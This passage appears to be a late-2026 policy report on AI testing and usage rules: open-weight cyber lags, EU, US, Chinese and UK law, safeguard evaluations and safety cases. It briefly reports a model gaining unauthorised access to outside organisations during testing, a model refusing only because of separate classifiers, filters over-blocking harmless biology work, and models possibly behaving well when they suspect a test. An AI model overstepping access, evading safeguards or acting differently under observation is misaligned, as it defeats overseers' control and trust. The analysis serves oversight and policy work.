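Open-weight models seem to be further behind at hacking. The research group Epoch AI put the lag at six to seven months in October 2026, based on GLM-5.3, when Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were not yet public (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had estimated four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI concluded in December that the gap had broadly held.

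The measured lag of open-weight models also depends on the benchmark. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of roughly eight to ten months on benchmarks with private questions, but only four to six on public ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not, so public benchmarks may understate the lag.

Because of these lags, a limit on a closed model mainly gives defenders more time. After Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April, the partners it chose found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Fasano and colleagues wrote that models with similar abilities had arrived by September. If a hospital takes nine months to replace a vulnerable system and the lag is six months, the hospital is exposed for the last three. Replacing the system faster would help the hospital as much as a longer lag.

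Security fixes can also help attackers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an experiment in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each, using security fixes that the developers had published but not yet sent to users. A software maker that publishes fixes before users can install them gives attackers more time to exploit the flaws.

Anthropic's December filters on code-breaking research have the same limit. If open-weight models match Fable 5.2's mathematical ability within three to seven months of its release, someone could do that research without the filters by mid-2027. Many organisations will probably still be using the old cryptography then.

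Developers should review their older filters from time to time. Once a determined attacker can get the same help elsewhere, a filter prevents less harm but still blocks just as many honest customers. Developers shouldn't drop a filter as soon as an open-weight model can give the same help, though, because that model may not be easy for everyone to use.

### What people gain from open weights

A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own servers, so patients' records never leave the building. Nobody else can change or withdraw the model after the hospital has tested it. AISI also points out that some safety research requires access to the weights.

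Mozilla, which campaigns for openness, gives examples of open AI projects that commercial developers might never have pursued. A New Zealand broadcaster is building speech models for te reo Māori, and farmers in East Africa can diagnose cassava disease on a phone with no signal. Benefits like these are one reason some laws exempt open models from certain duties.

None of these projects needs a model that can take over a company's network, so they could continue under Toh and Jain's tiers, which would bar only the most capable models from public download.

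The strongest objection comes from security work. A self-employed researcher turned away by a verified access programme can use GLM-5.3 to look for flaws without asking anyone. So can a cryptographer who runs into Anthropic's filters when trying to test a new cipher. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that GLM-5.3's abilities can help defenders as well as attackers.

Whether attackers or defenders gain more from an open-weight model that can hack depends largely on how fast organisations repair their software. That speed varies too much to support a general ban on such models. The case against publishing is much stronger for a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, because software updates can't protect people from a pathogen.

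### What hosting companies can do

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at four bits each, they take up about 1.4 terabytes, far more than a home computer's memory can hold. Most people who want to use the model will rent access from a company that runs it, and that company can filter requests, monitor accounts and ban users much as a developer would.

Hosts have less reason to be strict, though, because customers can take the same model to a competitor. They may also have little money for checks because they charge so little. At the prices AISI compared, a long hacking run cost about $85 on Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro. A well-funded criminal group can avoid hosts' checks by renting bare servers and running the model itself.

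Image generators are much smaller, and many run on a home computer. For these, the website that distributes the files has more influence than any company that runs them. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found nearly 35,000 downloadable model variants made to imitate identifiable people, 96% of them women. Users had downloaded these variants almost 15 million times. Most were on Civitai, a site for sharing image models.

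Civitai banned models made to depict real people in May 2025, under pressure from payment companies. The ban made the files harder to find, but it couldn't remove copies people had already downloaded.

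## What do laws require of testing and usage rules?

Most laws on generative AI require developers to disclose what they test and which uses they forbid, but let them decide how a test result should change their usage rules. The European Union and California each require both kinds of information in a single document. China sets pass marks for the tests. Britain has a government body that tests leading models, but no general law requires developers to give it access to their models.

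| Regime | Testing | Usage rules | Link between the two | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Evaluation and adversarial testing of the most advanced models | Developers document their policy and give it to businesses that build on the model | One file holds both, and a voluntary code lists usage limits as a response to risk | AI Office; fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
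| California | Large developers publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments | Developers publish general restrictions on use | One report holds both | Attorney general; up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, from 2027 | Much like California | Much like California | Much like California | Attorney general; up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| US deception law | No duty to test | No duty to have rules, but claims about them must be true | None | Federal Trade Commission; usually an order first, then fines for breaking it |
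| China | Security assessment of many public services before launch | Providers must act against users who break the law | The tests cover the content that the rules forbid | Cyberspace Administration; correction orders and suspension |
| United Kingdom | Voluntary government testing | No general duty | None | No penalty for refusing a test |

### What EU developers must write down

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, to keep a technical file and give it to the AI Office on request. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. *Article 53* (European Commission) requires the file to describe how the developer tested the model and the results. *Annex XI* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) also requires it to include the model's acceptable use policies.

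Businesses that build on the model are entitled to less information. The European Commission's *Annex XII* entitles them to the usage policy but doesn't list evaluation results. A developer that forbids sexual roleplay with minors must therefore tell a company making a homework tutor about that rule. The developer must also give the company enough information to understand the model's limitations, but doesn't have to say how often the model broke the rule in tests.

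The Act places further duties on developers of models that pose "systemic risk", which it presumes if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, attack it to find weaknesses, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*. These requirements do not specify how many trials to run or what result is too dangerous.

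### How the Code of Practice connects tests and rules

The detail is in a voluntary code that independent experts wrote for the Commission in 2025. A developer can show that it complies with the Act by following the code. A developer that doesn't sign has to show compliance in some other way. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, and xAI as having signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta, Moonshot and Z.ai are not on the list.

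Under the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a developer divides each systemic risk into measurable tiers, estimates where its model falls, and continues only if the risk is acceptable. Otherwise, it must first reduce the risk. Its options include withholding the model and "adjusting licenses or usage restrictions". This is the clearest link between a test result and a usage policy in any of these regimes. But the developer chooses the response, so it could add a filter and leave the policy unchanged.

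The code also covers the reverse, using evidence of misuse to assess risk. Developers must monitor their models after release, and one of the code's 11 suggestions for doing so is to collect information about breaches of use restrictions and the incidents that follow. A developer could instead rely on other suggestions, such as user feedback and rewards for finding bugs.

The code also requires developers to leave a safety margin in case tests fail to bring out a model's full capabilities, and to define at least one risk tier that the model has not reached. Astra is at the top of OpenAI's scale for hacking, so OpenAI needs a higher tier or a separate EU scale to meet the code.

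Signatories generally must also involve independent outside evaluators. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopedia article on the code, lists two exemptions, one for a model about as safe as one that already complies and one for a developer that can't find a qualified evaluator. After release, the developer must give a suitable number of evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against them for publishing their findings, and it normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days.

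These protections would help a university team that the developer has accepted, but they don't clearly help a researcher who starts testing without asking, which OpenAI's usage policy forbids. A developer that publishes narrow selection criteria could exclude its harshest critics while still following most of the code.

The developer also writes the central document, a report to the AI Office that sets out the risks and explains why they are acceptable. It must do this before putting the model on the market, but it doesn't need the AI Office's approval to release it. The signatories of an open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, complain that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results itself.

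### Uses that the EU bans outright

Some of the EU's rules work like a usage policy that companies can't change. The AI Act bans certain kinds of manipulation, social scoring, and predicting crime solely by profiling people. It also bans emotion recognition at work and in schools, except for medical or safety reasons, according to the European Commission's answers to common questions. A call centre that uses a model to detect anger in its employees' voices can break the law even if the developer's policy allows it. Fines for banned practices go up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, more than double the percentage for breaking the rules on models.

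The AI Office enforces the rules for a chatbot whose provider also made the underlying model, while national authorities enforce them for most other systems, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The call centre's case would normally go to a national authority. The Commission warns that these authorities need adequate resources.

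In 2026, the EU amended the Act through a package called the AI Omnibus, which added the ban on AI tools that undress people. The ban took effect on 2 December. But the package postponed the rules for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to 2 December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

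The delay makes private rules more important for now. Anthropic's usage policy already requires employers that use Claude to rank applicants to have a qualified person review the ranking. The AI Act's requirement for human oversight of such software doesn't apply yet. Data protection law already restricts some fully automated decisions, but an applicant who suspects that nobody reviewed the ranking can't sue under Anthropic's contract with the employer.

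### Open models in EU law

The developer of an open-source model doesn't have to keep the technical file or supply the information for other businesses, so those provisions don't require it to document a usage policy. The exemption doesn't apply if the model poses systemic risk. This boundary is sensible because a small model for diagnosing cassava disease shouldn't need the same paperwork as a model that can take over a company's network.

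For dangerous models, the code requires safeguards that are robust enough against attacks such as fine-tuning, taking into account how the developer distributes the model. A developer that publishes weights can hardly rely on trained refusals to meet this requirement. It would need to show that the model lacks the dangerous ability or that the ability is difficult to restore.

The Commission's strongest powers are also weaker here, because an order to withdraw a model would not reach the copies people had already downloaded.

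### What the Commission has done so far

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on models since 2 August 2026. It can request documents, obtain access to a model for its own tests, require safeguards, and restrict or recall a model. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). A company with €40 billion in turnover could therefore be fined up to €1.2 billion.

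The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical discussions with developers as the AI Office's "first tool of choice", with formal powers reserved for cases where discussions aren't enough. The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

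The hardest case so far concerns accidents during testing. It covers the Hugging Face breach and an Anthropic model that gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), citing a Euronews story, reports that both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. In November, the Commission asked for more information, including the number of incidents and how the companies had changed their safety practices.

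In September, a Commission spokesman warned that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By early December, it was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open that month or in January, according to people familiar with the matter quoted by Bloomberg (relayed by Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Officially, the Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

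It isn't clear whether the Act covers these incidents. It exempts research, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or development before they reach the market. Some lawyers conclude that the Commission has no authority over testing. But Article 55 requires developers to reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. The word "development" would add very little if the duty began only at release. The exemption is also harder to invoke if the tested model was already on the market.

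If the lawyers are right, the law sets no requirements while a developer has a model's safeguards turned off to find out how dangerous it is. The EU would then have to rely on commitments such as OpenAI's promise to protect Critical models during development.

A long dispute might not protect the companies from a fine. Draft procedural rules described by Rijo (2026) in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* would give the AI Office five years to impose one. Six kinds of investigative step would each restart that period, up to a limit of ten years.

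### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. When they release a new model, they must publish a report that includes the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on using it.

Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk in their release reports and say to what extent outside evaluators were involved. They must publish a frontier safety framework and follow it. The law therefore makes a voluntary document binding, though developers still choose most of what they promise. They can also change the framework if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days, so SB 53 would not have stopped Anthropic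 from dropping its unconditional promise to pause.

The restrictions and risk assessments in a developer's report needn't cover the same harms. The assessments need only address catastrophic risks, which SB 53 defines as those that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A developer could therefore list bans on sexual deepfakes, fake invoices and harassment without publishing any tests of whether its model helps with those activities.

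SB 53 is clearer than the EU's Act about what happens inside a company. Large developers must regularly send summaries to the state of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their models. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. But loss of control over a model counts as such an incident mainly when it causes death or injury, so a break-in like the one at Hugging Face may not qualify.

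Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. A company with $40 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in about 13 minutes. The law probably works more through publicity and its protection for employees who report dangers than through fines.

New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature first passed a version that forbade releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that removed that ban and brought the law close to California's. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, less time than California does, and is creating an office in its financial regulator to oversee them.

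The original ban would have let a court ask whether releasing a model was reasonable, whatever the developer's framework allowed. That would have been a stronger check than disclosure but hard to apply, because the court would have had to decide what risk was reasonable with no accepted way to measure it.

### When a published policy becomes a promise

The United States has no general federal law that requires developers to test their models. But a law that long predates generative AI forbids companies to deceive people. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces it, asks whether a statement is likely to mislead customers who act reasonably, and whether it matters to their decisions. The agency doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead.

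A usage policy mostly sets rules for customers, and a rule against using the model for fraud doesn't guarantee that nobody will. But companies also make claims about their own conduct. If a developer writes that it monitors every account for weapons work but monitors only one in ten, it has misled any business that chose the model partly for that reason. A chatbot maker likewise misleads parents if it tells them it will alert them to signs of self-harm and rarely does.

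Test results can also be a kind of promise. If a system card reports that a model resists 99% of attacks, but the developer left out the attacks that worked best, customers who read the figure will think the product is safer than the developer knows it to be. An honest mistake is easier to forgive, especially if the developer corrects it quickly, as OpenAI did with Astra's health scores.

The FTC has done this before with privacy policies. In 1998 it accused the website company GeoCities of misrepresenting how it used people's personal information. A first case usually ends in an order that sets rules for the company's conduct, and the company faces large penalties if it breaks them. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion over violations of a 2012 order.

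In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. The agency wanted documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and people at other AI companies received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic said the inquiry could lead to significant costs and to changes in how it designs its models. The FTC had not accused either company of deception.

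Under deception law, the company that promises least is the safest from liability. A lawyer who reads "we review every flagged account" will suggest "we may review flagged accounts", and the public will learn less. This is a good argument for laws like SB 53, which require developers to publish something definite. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

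### Could Congress override the states?

Congress can pass a federal law that overrides state laws, which is called pre-emption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order can't repeal California's SB 53, which applies unless Congress, a court or the state itself stops it.

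Developers could fairly complain about having to follow 50 different laws, because they release the same model in every state. That complaint isn't strong against the two laws that exist, since New York rewrote its law to resemble California's. Replacing the state laws with a federal law that imposes similar duties would save some paperwork, but a federal law that only cancelled them would leave no public authority entitled to see a developer's risk assessments.

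The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature. That signature is hard to count on, since Trump told foreign leaders on 19 November that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", but a bargain remains possible.

### China's pass marks

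China regulates generative AI mainly as a service offered to the public. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (2023) require providers whose services could influence public opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. The measures don't cover research that the public can't use.

The 2024 version of the official testing standard was unusually specific. It required providers to prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90% of the sampled answers had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. The last requirement is a good idea because it penalises a model that refuses too much, and Western laws lack it.

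These tests measure what a model outputs, and the first category of forbidden content is anything that violates "core socialist values". A high score can therefore mean that a chatbot censors politics effectively, but it is little evidence of whether the model could break into a network. Even for content that every country forbids, a 90% pass mark would be very lenient, because it would allow 100 bad answers in 1,000.

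China also legally requires providers to enforce usage rules. A provider that finds someone using its service for illegal activities must warn the user, restrict them or end their service, then keep records and report the matter. Chinese providers have much less choice than OpenAI, which decides for itself when to call the police about a violent user. The Chinese requirement could prevent some crimes, but it also gives people who criticise the government reason to fear using a chatbot.

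The filing rules apply to services for people in mainland China. They cover Moonshot's own chatbot, but not an American company that downloads Kimi's weights and offers the model to American customers.

### Britain's voluntary testing

AISI tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. The UK government announced plans in 2024 to legislate for the most powerful models, but developers still have no general legal duty to test them or to publish a usage policy. Other laws, such as the Online Safety Act, apply to particular harms, as in the case of Grok on X.

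AISI's work is a good argument for the voluntary approach. Zero Energy revealed more publicly about GPT-6.2 Astra than a regulatory filing probably would have, and developers may share an unreleased model more readily with scientists than with a regulator that can fine them. But AISI had only four days with Astra before its launch, and no general law entitled it to more time. A developer that expected an embarrassing result could decline the test without penalty.

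Many countries have less than this. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, November 2026), a study for the World Internet Conference, examined public information from 24 countries. Most were better prepared institutionally than in technical testing and verification. Fewer than 30% had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

### Proposals for stronger laws

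The open letter to EU leaders calls for full enforcement of the existing Act, starting with the Commission's own evaluations and extending to fines and removal from the market. It also supports Canada's proposal for an international Technology Stability Board for AI. Meeting these requests depends more on staff and political will than on new law, at least if the courts accept that the Act covers testing.

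In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for new American legislation, with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside the labs. Under the proposal, the government could block risky training, and a developer would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

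The plan would address several complaints about the present system. An evaluator inside the company could start work on a model before anyone set a launch date. A government that could block training would no longer depend on the developer's own view of what "sufficiently" safe means. The proposals have much less to do with usage policies, so they would do little to limit harms that stem from customers' purposes rather than a model's abilities.

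David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The phrase describes a regulator that serves the companies it is supposed to control. Established companies can benefit from strict rules if their smaller rivals can't afford to comply. If assessments and outside tests cost $20 million a year, that would be 0.05% of annual revenue for a company that brings in $40 billion, but 4% for one that brings in $500 million. Large developers also employ many of the people who know how to write the tests, so they could end up shaping a standard around their own methods.

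This is a serious objection to badly designed testing rules, but legislators can respond to it by exempting small developers, as SB 53 does from its heaviest duties, and by having public bodies write the tests. The objection is much less convincing against the waiting period and the power to block training, which would mainly restrict the developer with the strongest model, arguably Anthropic in November 2026.

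## How can anyone tell whether the two together are enough?

Testing and usage rules are enough if the harm that gets past both stays below a level that someone stated in advance. Nobody can observe this harm before a release, and much of it stays hidden afterwards. But outsiders can at least check whether a developer has tested for each kind of harm it forbids, and whether anyone has tried to break the safeguards.

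### A coverage table for one model

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and Claude Fable 5.2, described in its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), on 9 November. In both releases, Fable is available to everyone, and Mythos is the same model with looser safeguards for vetted users.

The table lists eight uses that Anthropic's current usage policy forbids and compares them with the tests in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. "Unknown" means the card's summary and list of tests don't settle the question. The threshold column covers thresholds in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy and any others the summary mentions.

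| Forbidden use | Ability tested? | Threshold? | Safeguard tested? | Use monitored? | Results public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making a known chemical or biological weapon | Yes | Yes, and the model has reached it | Unknown | Stated in general | Yes, for the ability |
| Breaking into computer systems | Yes | No | Yes, by Anthropic and outsiders | Stated in general | Yes |
| Running a covert influence campaign | Yes | Yes | Unknown | Stated in general | Yes, but inconclusive |
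| Sexually exploiting children | Unknown | No | Yes, the model's responses | Yes, with reports to the authorities | Yes |
| Encouraging suicide or self-harm | Unknown | No | Yes, the model's responses | Stated in general | Yes |
| Spreading false information about elections | Unknown | No | Yes, the model's responses | Yes, with a published rate | Yes |
| Sending fake invoices | Unknown | No | Unknown | Stated in general | Unknown |
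| Tracking someone without consent | Unknown | No | Unknown | Stated in general | Unknown |

Anthropic may not have neglected the harms in the last two rows, because it also ran a general set of harmful requests that may have included fraud and stalking. But a customer who wants to know how well Claude resists a stalker's requests can't find out from the summary.

The gap in the weapons row is more worrying, because Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It therefore kept the biological safeguards it had used for Fable 5, but the summary gives no result for how well they withstand attack. Anthropic has good reason to withhold the details, which could help an attacker, but a score alone would be much less risky to publish.

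A test score in the range of a threshold can also mean very little. In the influence campaign test, a version of the model without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appears saturated and the people being persuaded were simulated.

The rule and the filters don't fully match even in the row on hacking, the best documented of the eight. The usage policy forbids people to look for flaws in a system without its owner's permission. Fable 5.1's filters let anyone look for flaws in source code, because programmers need to check their own work and the filters can't identify the code's owner. Anthropic has to rely on account monitoring and users' honesty where the filters don't enforce this rule. Anthropic also found that Fable 5.1 is somewhat more likely than Claude Opus 5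 to accept claims of permission it can't verify.

The right entry can depend on where someone uses the model. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. It did better on Anthropic's own website, which adds safety instructions to each conversation. A business that builds its own chatbot may not add them.

The entries also go out of date. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that in August Anthropic cut the number of biology requests that Fable 5 blocked by about 85% because the filters were stopping too much harmless work, although it still barred subjects such as virology and toxicology. Test results from July would no longer have described the filters accurately. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* explains that many of the requests flagged by Fable 5.2's safeguards go to a less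 capable model. A good test has to check the weaker model's answer as well as whether the switch happened.

A score based on the number of "yes" entries would hide how often people attempt each forbidden use and how much harm it could do. Suppose a developer covers seven of eight forbidden uses and misses fraud. If fraud makes up 90% of attempted misuse, the developer has covered only a tenth of the attempts. If it misses biological weapons instead, it might cover 99.99% of the attempts but leave out the use that could kill the most people. Ulurmak and Kurban similarly recommend reporting a model's abilities, its behaviour under attack and its developer's openness separately, because a single safety score would conceal a weakness in one of them.

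### Why the layers don't simply multiply

Suppose a filter stops 95% of attempts at some kind of misuse, and monitoring catches 90% of the rest. Then 0.5% of attempts (5% × 10%) get past both, or 500 out of every 100,000.

The figure of 500 attempts holds only if monitoring catches 90% of the attempts that get past the filter, and a developer is more likely to have measured that rate on attempts of every kind. If the filter and the monitoring rely on the same written definition of fraud, a scam that doesn't fit the definition may get past both. Monitoring might then catch only 40% of what the filter misses, so 3% of all attempts (5% × 60%) would get past both, or 3,000 instead of 500.

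A developer can find this out by running its monitoring on only the attempts that got through the filter. With 1,000 realistic attempts, it should expect about five to get past both layers in the first case and 30 in the second, so even a fairly small test would show the difference. Making the attempts realistic is the difficult part. Monitoring covers weeks of activity, so the testers need accounts with a believable history. They also need to think of scams that the people who wrote the definition did not anticipate.

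A strong layer can also hide a weak one. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes how an outside team tested several versions of OpenAI's model before its November release. In one test, the team asked for help evading biosecurity screening. Every version with the full safeguards refused. But an early version rarely refused when OpenAI switched off the separate classifiers, although earlier models such as GPT-6 Astra had refused under the same conditions.

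A tester with access only to the finished product would have reported a perfect score. That score would have been accurate, but the classifiers accounted for nearly all of it, so anyone who got around them would have met almost no resistance from the model. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test without the classifiers' help. Because OpenAI knew which test the model had failed, this result is weaker evidence that the model would refuse other dangerous requests.

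### What a safeguard evaluation needs to establish

AISI published principles for evaluating safeguards against misuse in 2025. They set out five steps, which are easier to follow with an example.

1. The developer states what its safeguards must prevent, and by whom. For instance, a fraudster with £500 and a week to spare must not be able to get convincing fake invoices for 100 companies.
2. It describes the safeguards it will use, such as trained refusals, a classifier and limits on new accounts.
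3. It gathers evidence that they work, including from red teams, people whose job is to defeat them.
4. It plans how to keep checking after release, and what would make it test again.
5. It argues that the evidence and the plan are sufficient for the requirement in the first step.

Developers often publish the third step without the first. A model that refuses 95% of fraudulent requests may not stop the fraudster in the example, who could send 50 requests in an afternoon. If the requirement mentions time and money, the red team can measure how long it takes a skilled person to get what the fraudster needs.

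Anthropic reported finding no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1. This is more informative than an average refusal rate because it concerns the worst failure anyone found. How reassuring it is still depends on how many people looked, how skilled they were and how long they had.

The fourth step matters because a safeguard can become less effective even if nobody changes it, for instance when someone posts a working jailbreak online. The developer therefore needs to keep attacking its own product and watch for new attack methods that others share.

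### How a safety case works

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's residual risk is below a stated level. Operators of nuclear plants and railways have used them for decades. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, works through one for an imaginary AI assistant that could help people cause serious harm.

The imaginary developer first asks a red team to get forbidden help from the assistant, and records how much effort this takes, including the effort of recovering from bans. The developer then puts this estimate into a model of "uplift", along with estimates of how many people try to cause the harm each year, how much effort they will make, and how likely they are to succeed with and without the assistant. Safeguards reduce the expected harm because some people give up and others lose time they would have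 spent on their project.

Here is a simplified version of the argument with invented numbers. Suppose 1,000 people a year attempt some terrible act. Each has a one in 100,000 chance of succeeding alone and a one in 10,000 chance with the assistant's full help.

| Situation | Share who get full help | Expected successes a year | Roughly once every |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0% | 0.010 | 100 years |
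| Assistant without safeguards | 100% | 0.100 | 10 years |
| Safeguards work as the red team estimates | 20% | 0.028 | 36 years |
| Attackers are better than the red team | 50% | 0.055 | 18 years |

If the developer has promised that its assistant will add no more than 0.02 successes a year, the third row meets that limit at 0.018 and the fourth exceeds it at 0.045. The two rows have the same safeguards and differ only in the estimate of the attackers' skill.

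The red team therefore has to be at least as good at evading safeguards as the people it stands in for. That is plausible if the red team consists of professionals and the attackers are isolated novices, but much less so if a novice can buy a jailbreak from a professional.

The assumed number of attackers is harder to justify. A bank can count attempted frauds, but nobody has a reliable count of the people who would try to make a biological weapon if it became easier. With 3,000 attackers instead of 1,000, the third row would add 0.054 successes a year and fail by a wide margin. The chance of success without help is just as uncertain, because there have been so few attempts.

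The developer in the example also has to respond faster than attackers can act. It keeps the red team working after release and updates the estimate when evasion gets easier. If a weapon takes a year to make and the developer can fix a jailbreak in a week, most attackers will lose the model's help long before they finish. This reasoning fails for harms that need only one answer from the model, and for open-weight models.

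The exercise is still useful despite these problems. Someone who thinks there are 3,000 attackers can put that number in and see how the result changes, which is impossible with a statement that the safeguards are "robust". But a safety case with weak inputs can make a guess look like a measurement. A single figure is therefore a warning sign, and the developer should publish the range of results that its uncertain inputs allow.

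Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is a real document with a similar structure. In the part on misalignment, the risk that a model acts on aims its developer did not intend, most of the numbered claims express likelihood in words instead of figures. One claim is that severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has not noticed is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports this claim with four separate lines of evidence, including experience with earlier models and the latest tests, and judges that each one suggests such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

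Four such findings can together support "very unlikely" only if they could not all be wrong for the same reason. If models behave well whenever they suspect a test, Anthropic could be misled about both the earlier models and the current one. A filter and a monitor that share a definition have the same problem. Anthropic acknowledges in the report's limitations that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

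### What outside scorers have found

Other organisations have tried to judge developers by what they publish. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria. They took the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores.

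Anthropic got the highest total, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers also calculated that a company would score 54% if it copied the best practice of any competitor on every criterion. This is the most useful number in the study, because it is hard for a company to call a commitment impractical when a rival has already made it.

| Part of risk management | Median score | Score from copying the best competitor on each criterion |
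|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks, including safeguards against misuse | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. A safety case can't begin without a figure for tolerable risk, because there is nothing to compare the residual risk with. Seven companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. The researchers conclude that the frameworks may be more useful to the companies themselves than to outsiders trying to hold those companies to account.

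The scores measure written commitments, so a company that protects its models well but writes little about it would score badly. The researchers assessed whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and they acknowledge that scoring involves judgement. They work for SaferAI, and their criteria follow ideas the group had already published on how AI companies should manage risk. The ranking is a year old, and Anthropic and Google have both revised their frameworks since. But even a more generous marker would probably have found that none of the 12 had a usable definition of acceptable risk.

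The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on how open they are about many subjects, including how they enforce their usage policies. In 2023, only three of ten developers disclosed this. The average score across all subjects was about 40 out of 100 in the 2025 edition, down from 58 a year earlier, and companies were especially secretive about how people used their models after release and with what effects. Part of the fall may come from tougher questions and newly included companies such as xAI. You also can't tell from the overall average whether more developers now explain their enforcement. Because the index scores disclosure, a company can get full marks for describing a process that doesn't work.

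In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts which of 27 measures would work against four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The ranges in the table run from the risk with the least agreement to the one with the most.

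| Measure | Experts who agreed it would effectively reduce the risk |
|---|---|
| Reporting incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Risk assessments before release | 70–86% |
| Outside audits before release | 62–87% |
| Outside review of how a company tests | 63–83% |
| Filtering inputs and outputs | 51–84% |
| Limits set by a third party that halt development or release | 51–78% |

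The survey included a measure close to a usage policy, in which the developer prohibits high-stakes applications and checks who its customers are. The researchers' list of eight priorities included testing and outside scrutiny but not this measure. The list favoured measures that did well against all four risks at once, so the experts may still have thought prohibitions useful.

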